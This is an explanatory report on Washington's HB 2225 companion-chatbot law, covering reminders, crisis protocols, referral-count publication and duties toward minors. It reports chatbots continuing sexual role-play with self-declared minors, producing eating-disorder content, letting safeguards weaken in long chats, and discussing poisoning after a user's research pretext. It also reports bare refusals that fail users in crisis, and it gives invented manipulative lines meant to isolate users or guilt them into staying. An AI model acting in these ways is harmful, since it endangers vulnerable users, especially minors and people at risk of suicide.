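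The evidence is also mixed for making chatbots less human-like, an alternative to labelling them. In two large experiments, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that human-like design reliably led people to see the chatbot as more human, but changed engagement and trust only in certain groups.

Stopping use altogether seems to help more than reminders do. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found that people who gave up AI for the experiment became less lonely relative to a control group. The benefit was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it didn't depend on how much time they usually spent with AI each day. A reminder might help if it prompted people to take a break, but Washington's notice doesn't have to suggest one.

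### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that mandatory reminders may be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* gives their reasoning. People in relationships with chatbots already know the companion isn't human, and many confide in it for that reason, since it won't judge them or gossip. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it was meant to weaken.

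Their second worry is that reminders could cause distress. Some users take comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't real, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". A reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. In the most extreme case, Campos-Castillo says, it could encourage thoughts of leaving this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that a young person who died by suicide expressed in their final message.

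The trial by Kleinert and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the first argument. Participants who saw the AI label felt less close to their partner but confided no more than the others did. Both groups scored about 34 on a measure of self-disclosure that counts words about oneself, emotions and other people. This is only a partial answer, because telling a stranger that their partner is an AI is different from reminding a devoted user who already knows.

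The argument about distress is harder to dismiss, but it relies on indirect evidence: studies of how users feel and individual tragedies, neither of which shows what a reminder does. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves say that reminders may be useful in some contexts and call for research on wording and timing. A defender of the law can also point to people who are confused, and to children, whom the legislature considered more at risk of confusion. For them, a brief notice at the start is a small burden. The case for repeating it every three hours to an adult who already knows they are talking to a chatbot is much weaker.

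Laestadius wants researchers to work out when operators should pause reminders to protect users' mental health. Washington's law has no exception for users in distress, so an operator cannot skip a reminder. But it can give one early, because the law requires them "at least" every three hours. If a user is chatting about dinner after two and a half hours, that is a better time for a reminder than half an hour later, when the conversation may have turned to a breakup.

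## What must an operator do when a user mentions suicide or self-harm?

Section 5 of HB 2225 allows an operator to offer a companion chatbot only if the operator "maintains and implements" a crisis protocol. An operator without a protocol breaks the law even if no user is harmed, and so does one that writes a protocol but never uses it.

The law requires the operator to have a protocol with reasonable methods for recognizing when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, "including eating disorders". The operator must refer these users to appropriate crisis resources, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line, and either software or a person may make the referral. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from generating content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. The operator must publish the details of the protocol and a yearly count of its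 crisis referrals.

These duties protect adults as well as minors. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

### What the operator has to look for

The law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, whether or not the person means to die. The protocol applies to suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm "by users", so a mention of suicide alone doesn't trigger it. Someone grieving for a brother who died by suicide, or a student writing an essay on prevention, has not expressed a wish to die, so the operator may show them a hotline number but doesn't have to.

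Eating disorders don't fit this definition well, since people who eat too little are usually not trying to injure themselves. The law mentions eating disorders only in the clause on identifying users, not in the clauses on referrals and harmful content. An operator could therefore argue that it has to detect an eating disorder but need not block extreme dieting advice. A court would probably resist that reading, because detecting a disorder is pointless if the operator does nothing in response. A suicide hotline may be the wrong place to send someone with an eating disorder, so "appropriate" resources could mean a more specialized service.

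The legislature's statement of intent also mentions users in "emotional crisis", but section 5 does not. An operator has no duty under the protocol when a user has a panic attack or a delusion but shows no sign of self-harm.

### How detection works

Operators usually combine several methods. One is to train the language model to recognize a crisis and respond in the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company trained ChatGPT to acknowledge the feelings of users who want to hurt themselves and steer them toward help, including the 988 crisis line in the United States.

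A separate check comes from a classifier, a smaller AI model that reads the conversation and estimates whether it involves suicide or self-harm. If the estimate passes a threshold, the app shows a helpline banner, whatever the chatbot has written. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier like this for the company's chatbot, Claude. The classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. On a companion app, where many users role-play, that policy would interrupt a lot of stories. But an app that ignored fiction would miss users who talk about themselves through a character.

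Each method can catch cases the other misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. Another language model screened the conversations, and clinicians read those it flagged but Ash's classifier had not. They confirmed 80 cases of suicide risk or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had still provided crisis resources in 77 of them.

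A classifier that looks at one message at a time will miss some people. One Ash user explained a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, then used only the code in later messages, and the classifier didn't react. Reading the whole conversation would help, but companion users come back day after day, so the warning signs may be in an earlier chat. For this reason, OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company's latest safety updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it does not give the starting rate.

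Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in 86% of longer conversations. The tests of longer conversations also checked for more things, so length may not explain the whole gap. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its newest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. Companion users often chat for hours, so an operator that tests only short exchanges would have trouble showing that its methods are reasonable.

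Human review is the slowest method, and companies tend to reserve it for the most serious steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that can alert an adult the user chose in advance. Automated monitoring flags a conversation, and a small team of trained people reviews it before ChatGPT alerts the contact.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Few users are suicidal at any given time, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 users and 0.15% of them are at risk. Its detector catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

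| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the alerts are correct, and the detector misses 150 people at risk. A lower threshold would find some of them but would also flag more of the 998,500 users who are not at risk. Reducing false alerts has a bigger effect on the share of alerts that are correct. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users who are not at risk instead of 1%, that share would rise to about 57%.

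OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure leaves out people who only hint at such thoughts or never mention them, and the share over a whole year would be higher. OpenAI warned that these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate could change substantially. Its May 2026 update gave no new figure.

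The rate also varies by product. Clinicians found suicide risk or self-harm in six (1%) of 600 randomly sampled Ash conversations. The screening model that Stamatis and colleagues used had flagged all six, plus five others, so 55% of its alerts were correct. Six cases are too few to show that the model rarely misses risk, and its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Its alerts were more accurate than those in the example mainly because risk was more common. If only 0.15% of conversations involved risk and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 15% of its alerts would be correct.

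Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the operator does with an alert. Washington requires only a referral, and most people who don't need the hotline number lose a few seconds reading it. If the operator sent police to every flagged user, nearly 10,000 of the visits would be mistakes. Human reviewers could filter out many false alerts, but reviewing all 11,335 alerts at five minutes each would take about 945 hours.

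### How well chatbots respond

Companion apps did much worse than general assistants in a 2025 study, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues). A researcher held 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots, posing as a teenager who had suicidal thoughts, had been sexually assaulted or was using drugs or alcohol. Two pediatricians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot was which. Companion apps referred the teenager to a specific resource in 11% of conversations, compared with 73% for general assistants. The pediatricians considered 22% of the companion apps' responses appropriate, compared with 83% for the assistants. The tests date from the first half of 2025, and some products have changed since.

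The newest large tests cover language models rather than companion apps. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's messages. The clinicians also wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and a panel of three AI models graded the replies. The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%.

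The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping users. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46% of those for de-escalation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted for connecting the user to help.

That figure overstates how far the models are from meeting Washington's requirements. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that the models still named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% of them, though the guidance was often incomplete or generic. If the replies that met every criterion also named one, the models failed to name one in only about 8% of the crises they recognized.

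Some models would still be a poor basis for a crisis protocol. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick met 20.2% of the criteria for recognizing a crisis, so an app built on it would need a good classifier. A safety filter caused another model to return a blank reply in 7.5% of conversations. The filter rarely blocked conversations about suicide plans but blocked about a third of those in which the user was becoming more agitated. A user who gets a blank reply gets no crisis referral unless the app adds one.

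The leading models did better in *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 models under various settings in 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96 out of 100, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Weaker models often sounded supportive without asking the questions needed to judge the danger. But K-Bench did not penalize models for steps they never reached, and some conversations ended before a referral, so a high score doesn't prove that a model would meet Washington's referral requirement.

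Clinicians disagree about these conversations. Two clinicians rating the severity of suicide risk in the same K-Bench conversation chose the same level 65.7% of the time. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Expert witnesses may well disagree too in a lawsuit over whether an operator used "reasonable methods."

#### Refusals and bare referrals

A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide can also fail the user. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk and Refusal* that a refusal, or a reply that offers only a crisis number, may not address what the person said. They gave eight models real social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When they added a response protocol developed with clinicians, the models refused less often and their replies were consistently less risky.

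Instructions of this kind are easy to add, but an operator needs to test them on its own model. In K-Bench, a more general therapeutic prompt improved the handling of risk in 24 comparisons and worsened it in 37, with the largest gains among weaker models. Washington's law requires neither the instructions nor the testing, and an operator can meet its referral requirement by providing only a hotline number.

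#### Eating disorders

The law's wording on eating disorders may be the hardest part to satisfy. Stamatis and colleagues gave Ash and six general-purpose models a published set of risky prompts and measured how often each one produced harmful content:

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 54.0% |
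| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 38.1% |

Every model did worse on eating disorders, and most did worse when the researchers added an innocent-sounding reason for the request. Newer models have replaced several of these, and the researchers tested the general-purpose models without the extra protections of a finished app, which can matter. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested the Claude app with teenage accounts, the app offered users in crisis a way to call or text 988 directly and held firm when they pushed back.

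But finished apps have had the same weakness with eating disorders. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become much better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed warning signs of other conditions, including eating disorders. An operator whose protocol is built only around suicide might not comply with the law.

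### Do hotline referrals help?

There is little evidence that a chatbot's referral gets people to call. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no research on whether young people use the resources chatbots suggest. In an interview study they cite, chatbots had referred adults in crisis to a crisis line, but none of the adults reported using one, and some found the referral distressing. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, a service chatbots might refer people to, yet they conclude that giving a suicidal young person a phone number or website is not enough.

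Helplines have trouble getting people to call even from their own websites. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's site. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% score high but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. These people had sought out a suicide prevention site, so chatbot users who see an unexpected banner may be even less likely to call. If one in ten of the 1,350 correctly flagged users in the earlier example contacted a hotline, it would reach 135 of the 1,500 people at risk.

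The evidence is somewhat better for people who do make contact. Zuromski and colleagues report that text-based crisis services staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but there is not enough evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behavior. The research review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes a study of 376 callers to the American Lifeline. Of the callers in crisis whom counselors referred to mental health care, 44% later used it.

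A chatbot could make the first step easier by connecting the user directly to a counselor, but researchers have not yet tested whether that improves outcomes. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes another option, a short digital safety plan that users make for when suicidal thoughts come up. Washington's referral requirement is still worth having because it costs little and may reach someone who has told nobody else, though there is no good basis yet for estimating how many people it will help.

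### What the law leaves to the operator

The law does not require an operator to contact parents or emergency services, even when a child describes a plan. There are good reasons to be cautious about requiring this. Vowels and colleagues point out that general-purpose chatbots usually cannot verify who or where a user is. Involving a parent could put some young people in more danger, and fear that someone will tell their parents or send them to a hospital already keeps people from seeking help. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

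OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature avoids some of these problems because the user chooses whom to involve. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, the contact is told that the user has discussed suicide but does not receive a transcript. OpenAI concedes that an alert may not always reflect what the person is going through, even after human review. The feature also works only for people who have set it up.

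The law sets no clinical standard. It doesn't require a clinician to help design the protocol, and it doesn't require the operator to measure how many users its detector misses. Oregon, by contrast, requires operators to follow clinical best practices for part of their protocol. Some companies go further than Washington requires. Anthropic, for example, says it uses evidence-based methods to assess how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when a user report or other outside referral raises a concern.

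The law also doesn't address repeated signs of crisis. If someone says ten nights in a row that they want to die, the operator can respond with the same hotline number each time. Tobey and colleagues found that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to escalate their response when the signs are repeated or severe. This omission is harder to defend than the one on emergency services, because following up need not involve anyone outside the chat. A companion chatbot that remembers a user's exam could also remember the last crisis, ask whether the user called the hotline and, if not, talk through why. A plaintiff might argue that a protocol without follow-up is unreasonable, but the law applies the word "reasonable" to identifying users at risk and preventing harmful content, not to the referral.

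## What must operators publish, and what will the numbers show?

Section 5(3) requires an operator to publish the details of its crisis protocol, including the safeguards it uses to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The operator must also publish "the number of crisis referral notifications issued to users in the preceding calendar year". Both must appear on the operator's website and inside any app that offers the chatbot. The bill as first filed required publication only on the website.

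Washington's law does not require operators to file anything with an agency, and it prescribes no form or deadline. A few paragraphs and a number on a help page could be enough. In California, operators will have to file their counts with a state office from July 2027. Lawyers and reporters still tend to describe Washington's requirement as a reporting duty. Morgan Lewis writes that operators must "publish annual reports", and OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026) said developers would have to "regularly report data".

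The duty to publish is continuous, so the lack of a deadline doesn't give operators extra time. On January 1, 2028, "the preceding calendar year" becomes 2027. An operator that leaves the old figure up until February while it checks the new one is arguably breaking the law throughout January.

### What counts as one notification

The law doesn't define "crisis referral notification". Suppose a user writes that she wants to die. The chatbot gives her the 988 number in its reply, and the app shows a banner with the same number. She keeps writing for an hour, and the banner appears four more times. The operator could count one notification for the whole crisis, five for the banners, or six for the banners and the chatbot's reply.

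Chatbots refer people in both ways. Anthropic, for example, tells users that Claude may display crisis resources in a banner or in its responses. Banners are easier to count because the app can log each one, whereas the operator has to search replies for referrals. But if "notification" meant only the banner, an operator whose chatbot gives out hotline numbers only in conversation would report zero. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* uses the word for a message "that refers the user to crisis service providers", whatever its form. Washington modeled its bill largely on California's, so six is probably the most faithful answer.

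Companies also show these messages to people who are not in crisis. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that a "Help is available" message can appear when OpenAI detects content that may relate to "mental or emotional distress", including on web pages opened in its Atlas browser. Anthropic's banner can appear in response to a short story. The count covers notifications "issued to users", including those the law didn't require, so an operator that offers help more widely than it must will probably publish a higher number.

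The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises companies to standardize their definition of "referral" and keep audit trails as they prepare for California's count. This would make one company's figures consistent from year to year, but another company could define the term differently.

### Whose referrals, and from which year

The law doesn't expressly limit the count to Washington. Its definition of an operator mentions "users in this state", but its definition of a user has no such limit, and section 5(3) refers only to "users". Read literally, section 5(3) calls for a worldwide total. A court might instead limit the count to Washington, because state laws normally govern what happens within the state and the legislature's statement of intent concerns chatbots "in Washington state".

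Washington has about 8 million of the country's 340 million people, so even a national count could be about 40 times the state's. An operator that knows roughly where its users are could publish both figures, clearly labeled.

It is also unclear whether operators must count referrals they made before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law asks for a figure from the preceding calendar year and makes no exception for 2026, so read literally, it requires operators to publish a 2026 figure on the first day. An operator could reply that Washington law did not require it to keep count in 2026, and that courts are reluctant to apply new duties to past conduct.

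The literal reading is probably stronger against an operator that has the data. Many should have it, because California's law, which took effect at the start of 2026, gave them a reason to keep records. An operator without records would do better to say so than to publish a zero, which readers would take to mean it referred nobody.

### How equal risk produces unequal counts

Suppose three operators each have 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at risk. Operator A uses a cautious detector that finds 60% of the users at risk and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, and it shows each flagged user one message a year. Operator B uses the detector from the earlier example of false alerts, which finds 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and it also shows each flagged user one message a year. Operator C uses A's detector but shows each flagged user the message six times a year.

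| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| At-risk users flagged | 900 | 1,350 | 900 |
| Other users flagged | 999 | 9,985 | 999 |
| Messages per flagged user | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Published count | 1,899 | 11,335 | 11,394 |

A and B have the same number of users at risk, but B's count is about six times A's, and B reaches 450 more people who need help. A reader could mistake the higher count for a sign that B's chatbot is more dangerous. B and C publish almost the same number for unrelated reasons, and C misses four times as many people at risk as B does.

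Differences in the number of users would distort comparisons of real counts even more. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported OpenAI's October 2025 estimate and its admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. If the other 91% of a million people each got one referral a week, ChatGPT would issue about 47 million referrals a year worldwide. A small companion app could report only a few hundred and still have a much worse problem.

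One person can also account for a large share of a small operator's count. According to the website AI Standard of Care, OpenAI argued in response to the Raine family's lawsuit that ChatGPT had advised Adam more than 100 times to consult crisis resources. A published total would not show whether 100 referrals went to one teenager or to 100 different people.

### Figures that would be comparable

The simplest improvement would be to count people instead of messages and divide by the number of active users. That would correct for size and repetition, but it wouldn't measure how well the detector works. For that, an operator would also need to publish the share of referred users who were at risk and the share of at-risk users who got a referral.

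| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People referred per 1,000 users | 1.9 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| Referred users who were at risk | 47% | 12% | 47% |
| At-risk users who got a referral | 60% | 90% | 60% |

Now A and C look alike, as they should, and we can see that B has chosen to find more of the people at risk and accept many more false alerts.

The last row is the most useful, but it is the hardest to measure because the operator has to find people its detector missed. At Operator A, about 600 of the 998,101 unflagged users are at risk, so reviewing the private conversations of 10,000 of these users at random would find about six. Scripted test conversations avoid the need to read private ones, but every company would have to use the same scripts.

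Anthropic reported an appropriate-response rate of 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 in longer conversations, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Those two figures can be compared because both models took the same test. But Anthropic designed the test and decided what counted as appropriate, so the 86% can't yet be compared with a figure from OpenAI. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes a workshop at which AI companies, clinicians and others broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to grade themselves by their own criteria. Participants wanted shared benchmarks, and several suggested that a neutral third party hold sensitive chat data for researchers.

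None of these rates measures whether a referral helped. Operators could start by publishing the share of people who opened the helpline link or started a call or text from it, which they could measure without reading conversations. Claude and Inflection AI's chatbot Pi send users to separate pages of the same helpline directory, run by the company ThroughLine, and visits to each page should be easy to count. Researchers would need those people's consent to study whether they reached a counselor and felt less distressed afterward. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists evaluating "outcomes that actually matter" among the field's unsolved problems.

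Better figures would also reduce users' privacy, because an operator that counts people rather than just messages has to remember who received a referral. Hanson points out in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that Washington's My Health My Data Act heavily restricts how companies process health information they infer about someone, including conclusions about their mental state.

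### What operators already publish

California's law already requires operators to post the details of their crisis protocols online, so several companies have a page they could adapt for Washington, though these pages vary a good deal.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) (Pi) | CHAI's *Safety Center* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator looks for | Possible thoughts of suicide or self-harm, fiction centered on them, requests for advice on helping someone else | Self-harm, suicidal thoughts and suicide-related content | Self-harm content in every user message |
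| What the user gets | A banner with local helplines, while Claude stays supportive | Acknowledgment of distress and local helplines; Pi may pause the chat | A referral if the user "expresses self-harm intent"; the app may refuse to reply or give a safer answer |
| Testing | Regular evaluation, with a link to results | In-house benchmarks, without results | None described |
| Referral count | None | None | None |

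Anthropic's protocol is the longest of the three. Inflection AI wrote its page specifically for California's law. CHAI doesn't cite the law, but its two short paragraphs closely follow the law's wording.

Even the short protocols include details that a referral count does not. CHAI scans for self-harm "content" but promises a referral only when someone expresses "intent", so a user who describes an urge to cut herself might get a refusal and no hotline number. Inflection AI may pause a conversation with someone in crisis, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to keep supporting them. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation can amount to abandoning the user. A parent choosing between these apps, or a clinician advising a patient, would learn more from that difference than from either company's referral count.

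None of the three pages would currently satisfy Washington's law. None gives a count or mentions eating disorders, which Washington's protocol must cover. The operators would also have to put the information inside their apps. How much detail Washington requires is uncertain, because "the details of the protocols" could mean anything from CHAI's two paragraphs to the threshold at which a classifier reacts.

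### Is publication a useful check?

Hanson explains that reporting duties like this one are meant to promote accountability and help policymakers judge whether safeguards work. She doubts that operators can produce accurate figures, since detectors miss people who only hint at suicidal thoughts. That criticism doesn't quite fit Washington's law, because a count of messages sent can be accurate however many people the detector misses, though it would be a mistake to read it as the number of users in crisis.

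Washington assigns no agency to review the figures that operators publish, so any review will depend on journalists, researchers and plaintiffs' lawyers collecting them from websites and apps. In California, operators submit their data to the Department of Public Health, which plans to review it and use it for further policy recommendations.

Ranking companies by their published counts could reward the wrong behavior. An operator worried about headlines can lower its count by making its detector less sensitive or by showing the banner once instead of five times. A deliberately weak detector would violate the duty to use reasonable methods, but the published count wouldn't reveal it. An operator that wanted to look diligent could raise its count by showing a hotline number at the slightest mention of sadness. Role-play apps would be especially tempted to exclude fiction from detection. JanitorAI's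 *Suicide And Self-harm* allows characters to struggle with suicidal thoughts in serious stories, so a detector that flagged fiction could produce a huge count on that platform.

The law has no rule for withholding very small counts. If a hobbyist's chatbot has 20 users who know one another and its page lists one referral, the other users may be able to guess who received it.

Published protocols could teach people to evade detection, but this risk is easy to exaggerate because users already work out how to do it. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who, while suicidal, got a chatbot to discuss poisoning by telling it he was a student doing research. Operators should keep trigger words and numerical thresholds private because publishing them would make evasion easier, but a general description, like any of the three above, reveals little that would help.

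Publication could even reassure people who keep quiet because they fear what will happen if they talk. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police. Users can't learn that from the protocols of Anthropic, Inflection AI or CHAI, because none of them covers police involvement. One sentence about it would probably reassure a frightened user more than the referral count would.

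An outside auditor could examine thresholds and missed cases without publishing them, which would avoid much of the conflict between openness and secrecy. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of California's bill required regular third-party audits and a public summary of the findings. California dropped the audits but kept the referral count, and Washington's law also requires the count but not audits.

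## What changes when the user is a minor?

Section 4 of HB 2225 adds three duties for users under 18: hourly notices, reasonable measures against sexual content, and reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques. The duties apply if the operator "knows" the user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors", but the law doesn't define either term.

The bill as first filed applied only to users the operator knew were minors. The legislature later added chatbots directed to minors, so a company that makes an app for 12-year-olds can't avoid these duties by not asking users their age. To decide whether a chatbot is directed to minors, a court would probably look at its characters, subject matter and advertising, as federal regulators do under children's privacy law. But that law protects only children under 13, so it offers less guidance on an app that appeals equally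 to 16-year-olds and 25-year-olds.

Most teenagers use products built for a general audience. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 59% of American teenagers reported using ChatGPT, 23% Gemini and 20% Meta AI. On these products, the law's extra protections for minors will usually depend on whether the operator knows the user is a minor.

### What counts as knowing

"Knows" ordinarily means actual knowledge, which is more than a reason to suspect. BakerHostetler points out that operators have no duty to find out or verify a user's age. It thinks a broad reading could still cover minors who give their age in a chat, hint at it in a profile or are the subject of another user's report, though it expects operators to argue for a narrower reading. According to an AI-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill to regulate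 AI companion* (2026), a lawyer from the attorney general's office gave a user's own statement of age as an example of knowledge at a February hearing.

| What the operator has | Does it know the user is a minor? |
|---|---|
| A birth date from sign-up that makes the user 15 | Almost certainly |
| "I'm 14", typed in a chat | Probably, especially if the app saves it |
| A parent's report | Probably, once staff have read it |
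| "I have a chemistry test tomorrow" | Probably not, by itself |
| An estimate from an age-prediction system | Uncertain |

If the app had stored "is in ninth grade" and the chatbot mentioned it a week later, it would be hard for the operator to argue that it doesn't know what users type because no employee reads their chats.

References to school are weaker evidence because college students and teachers make them too. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used a language model to find Reddit posts that teenagers had probably written. They told it to treat a stated age as strong evidence, mentions of school or parents as supporting evidence, and slang as weak evidence. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95.4% of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it missed 26% of the teenage posts. The researchers did not verify anyone's age.

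The same method would be less reliable on a service used mostly by adults. The test results imply that teenagers wrote about 31% of the posts and that the model wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest. If only 5% of a chatbot's users were minors and the error rates stayed the same, about 71% of the model's flags would be correct.

OpenAI already predicts users' ages. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use the product and how long their account has existed. The system can move someone into the teen version even if they gave an adult's birth date. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company defaults to the safer version when it is unsure.

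An operator that predicts a user is probably 16 and moves the account to a teen version would have trouble telling a court that it didn't know the user was a minor, even though a prediction is not quite knowledge. The case is less clear if the system gives a 60% chance that the user is a minor and the operator does nothing.

Age prediction also misses many minors. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had classed minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the 100 million underage weekly users mentioned in the same report. OpenAI probably doesn't "know" that these users are minors unless something else reveals their age.

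### Does the law reward ignorance?

The law does not require age checks, and its text does not explain why. Privacy is a good reason to leave them out, since an operator can't identify children without checking adults too. For example, adults whom ChatGPT wrongly places in the teen version can prove their age by sending a live selfie or a government ID to another company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that many of these users were bothered more by having to give up additional personal information than by the extra step. In *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)*, his testimony on the Senate version, Pincus praised the bill for avoiding "harmful age verification requirements".

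The drawback is that operators who never ask users' ages may have fewer duties than those who do. The Reason Foundation argued instead that operators, unsure what they were supposed to know, would collect too much personal information or restrict lawful services for everyone. Both could happen, since a large company that fears lawsuits may check ages while a small one may prefer not to ask.

An operator can avoid the problem the Reason Foundation raises by giving all users the protections meant for minors, though adults would then lose romantic and sexual chat. An operator's ignorance of a user's age is harder to solve. The basic notice and the crisis protocol protect everyone, and the law covers children's apps whatever the operator knows. But a 15-year-old who uses a general companion app and never mentions their age gets none of section 4's protections. Courts sometimes treat deliberately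 avoiding a fact as knowing it, but failing to ask may not be enough. According to BakerHostetler, Oregon also protects users whom the operator has reason to believe are minors. The same wording in Washington's law would have made ignorance a weaker defense.

### Sexual content

An operator must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from producing "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue with minors". The rule covers text as well as images. The Reason Foundation objected that "suggestive dialogue" would leave courts to judge tone, context and intent. Flirting and innuendo probably count. The law has no express exception for sex education, so a cautious operator may block useful answers, such as factual information about contraception, even though the rule should not cover them.

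A user's refusal does not always stop a chatbot. In one post that Namvarpour and colleagues analyzed, a user said they had told a bot they were underage, but it continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact in the role-play. Another user set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Some users had to edit the bot's messages.

An operator needs a filter that checks the chatbot's replies, because it can't count on the chatbot to follow its assigned role. One failure wouldn't prove the operator's measures were unreasonable, but repeated sexual replies after a user has given their age would be much harder to defend. OpenAI says its teen version may reduce sexual, romantic and violent role-play.

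### The eight manipulative engagement techniques

Sanford reported that at the House hearing in January, Katie Davis of the University of Washington described "a new set of manipulative designs" that keep teenagers talking to AI companions about very personal topics. The Washington State Legislature describes manipulative engagement techniques as ones that "cause the AI companion chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship". It lists eight such techniques, shown here with invented lines of dialogue.

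| Technique | What a chatbot might write |
|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | "Come back at nine and tell me everything. I'm the one who listens." |
| Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | "You're the most fascinating person I've ever met. Tell me more!" |
| Mimicking a romantic partnership or building romantic bonds | "Good night, my love. I'm so happy you're mine." |
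| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut back or delete the account | "Fine, go. I'll just sit here in the dark." |
| Outputs designed to promote isolation, exclusive reliance or similar dependence | "Your friends don't understand you. You only need me." |
| Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | "Let's not tell your mom about this." |
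| Statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest the minor needs to return frequently | "If you skip a day, we'll lose what we have." |
| Soliciting gifts or purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship | "Upgrade tonight, or I won't be able to stay with you." |

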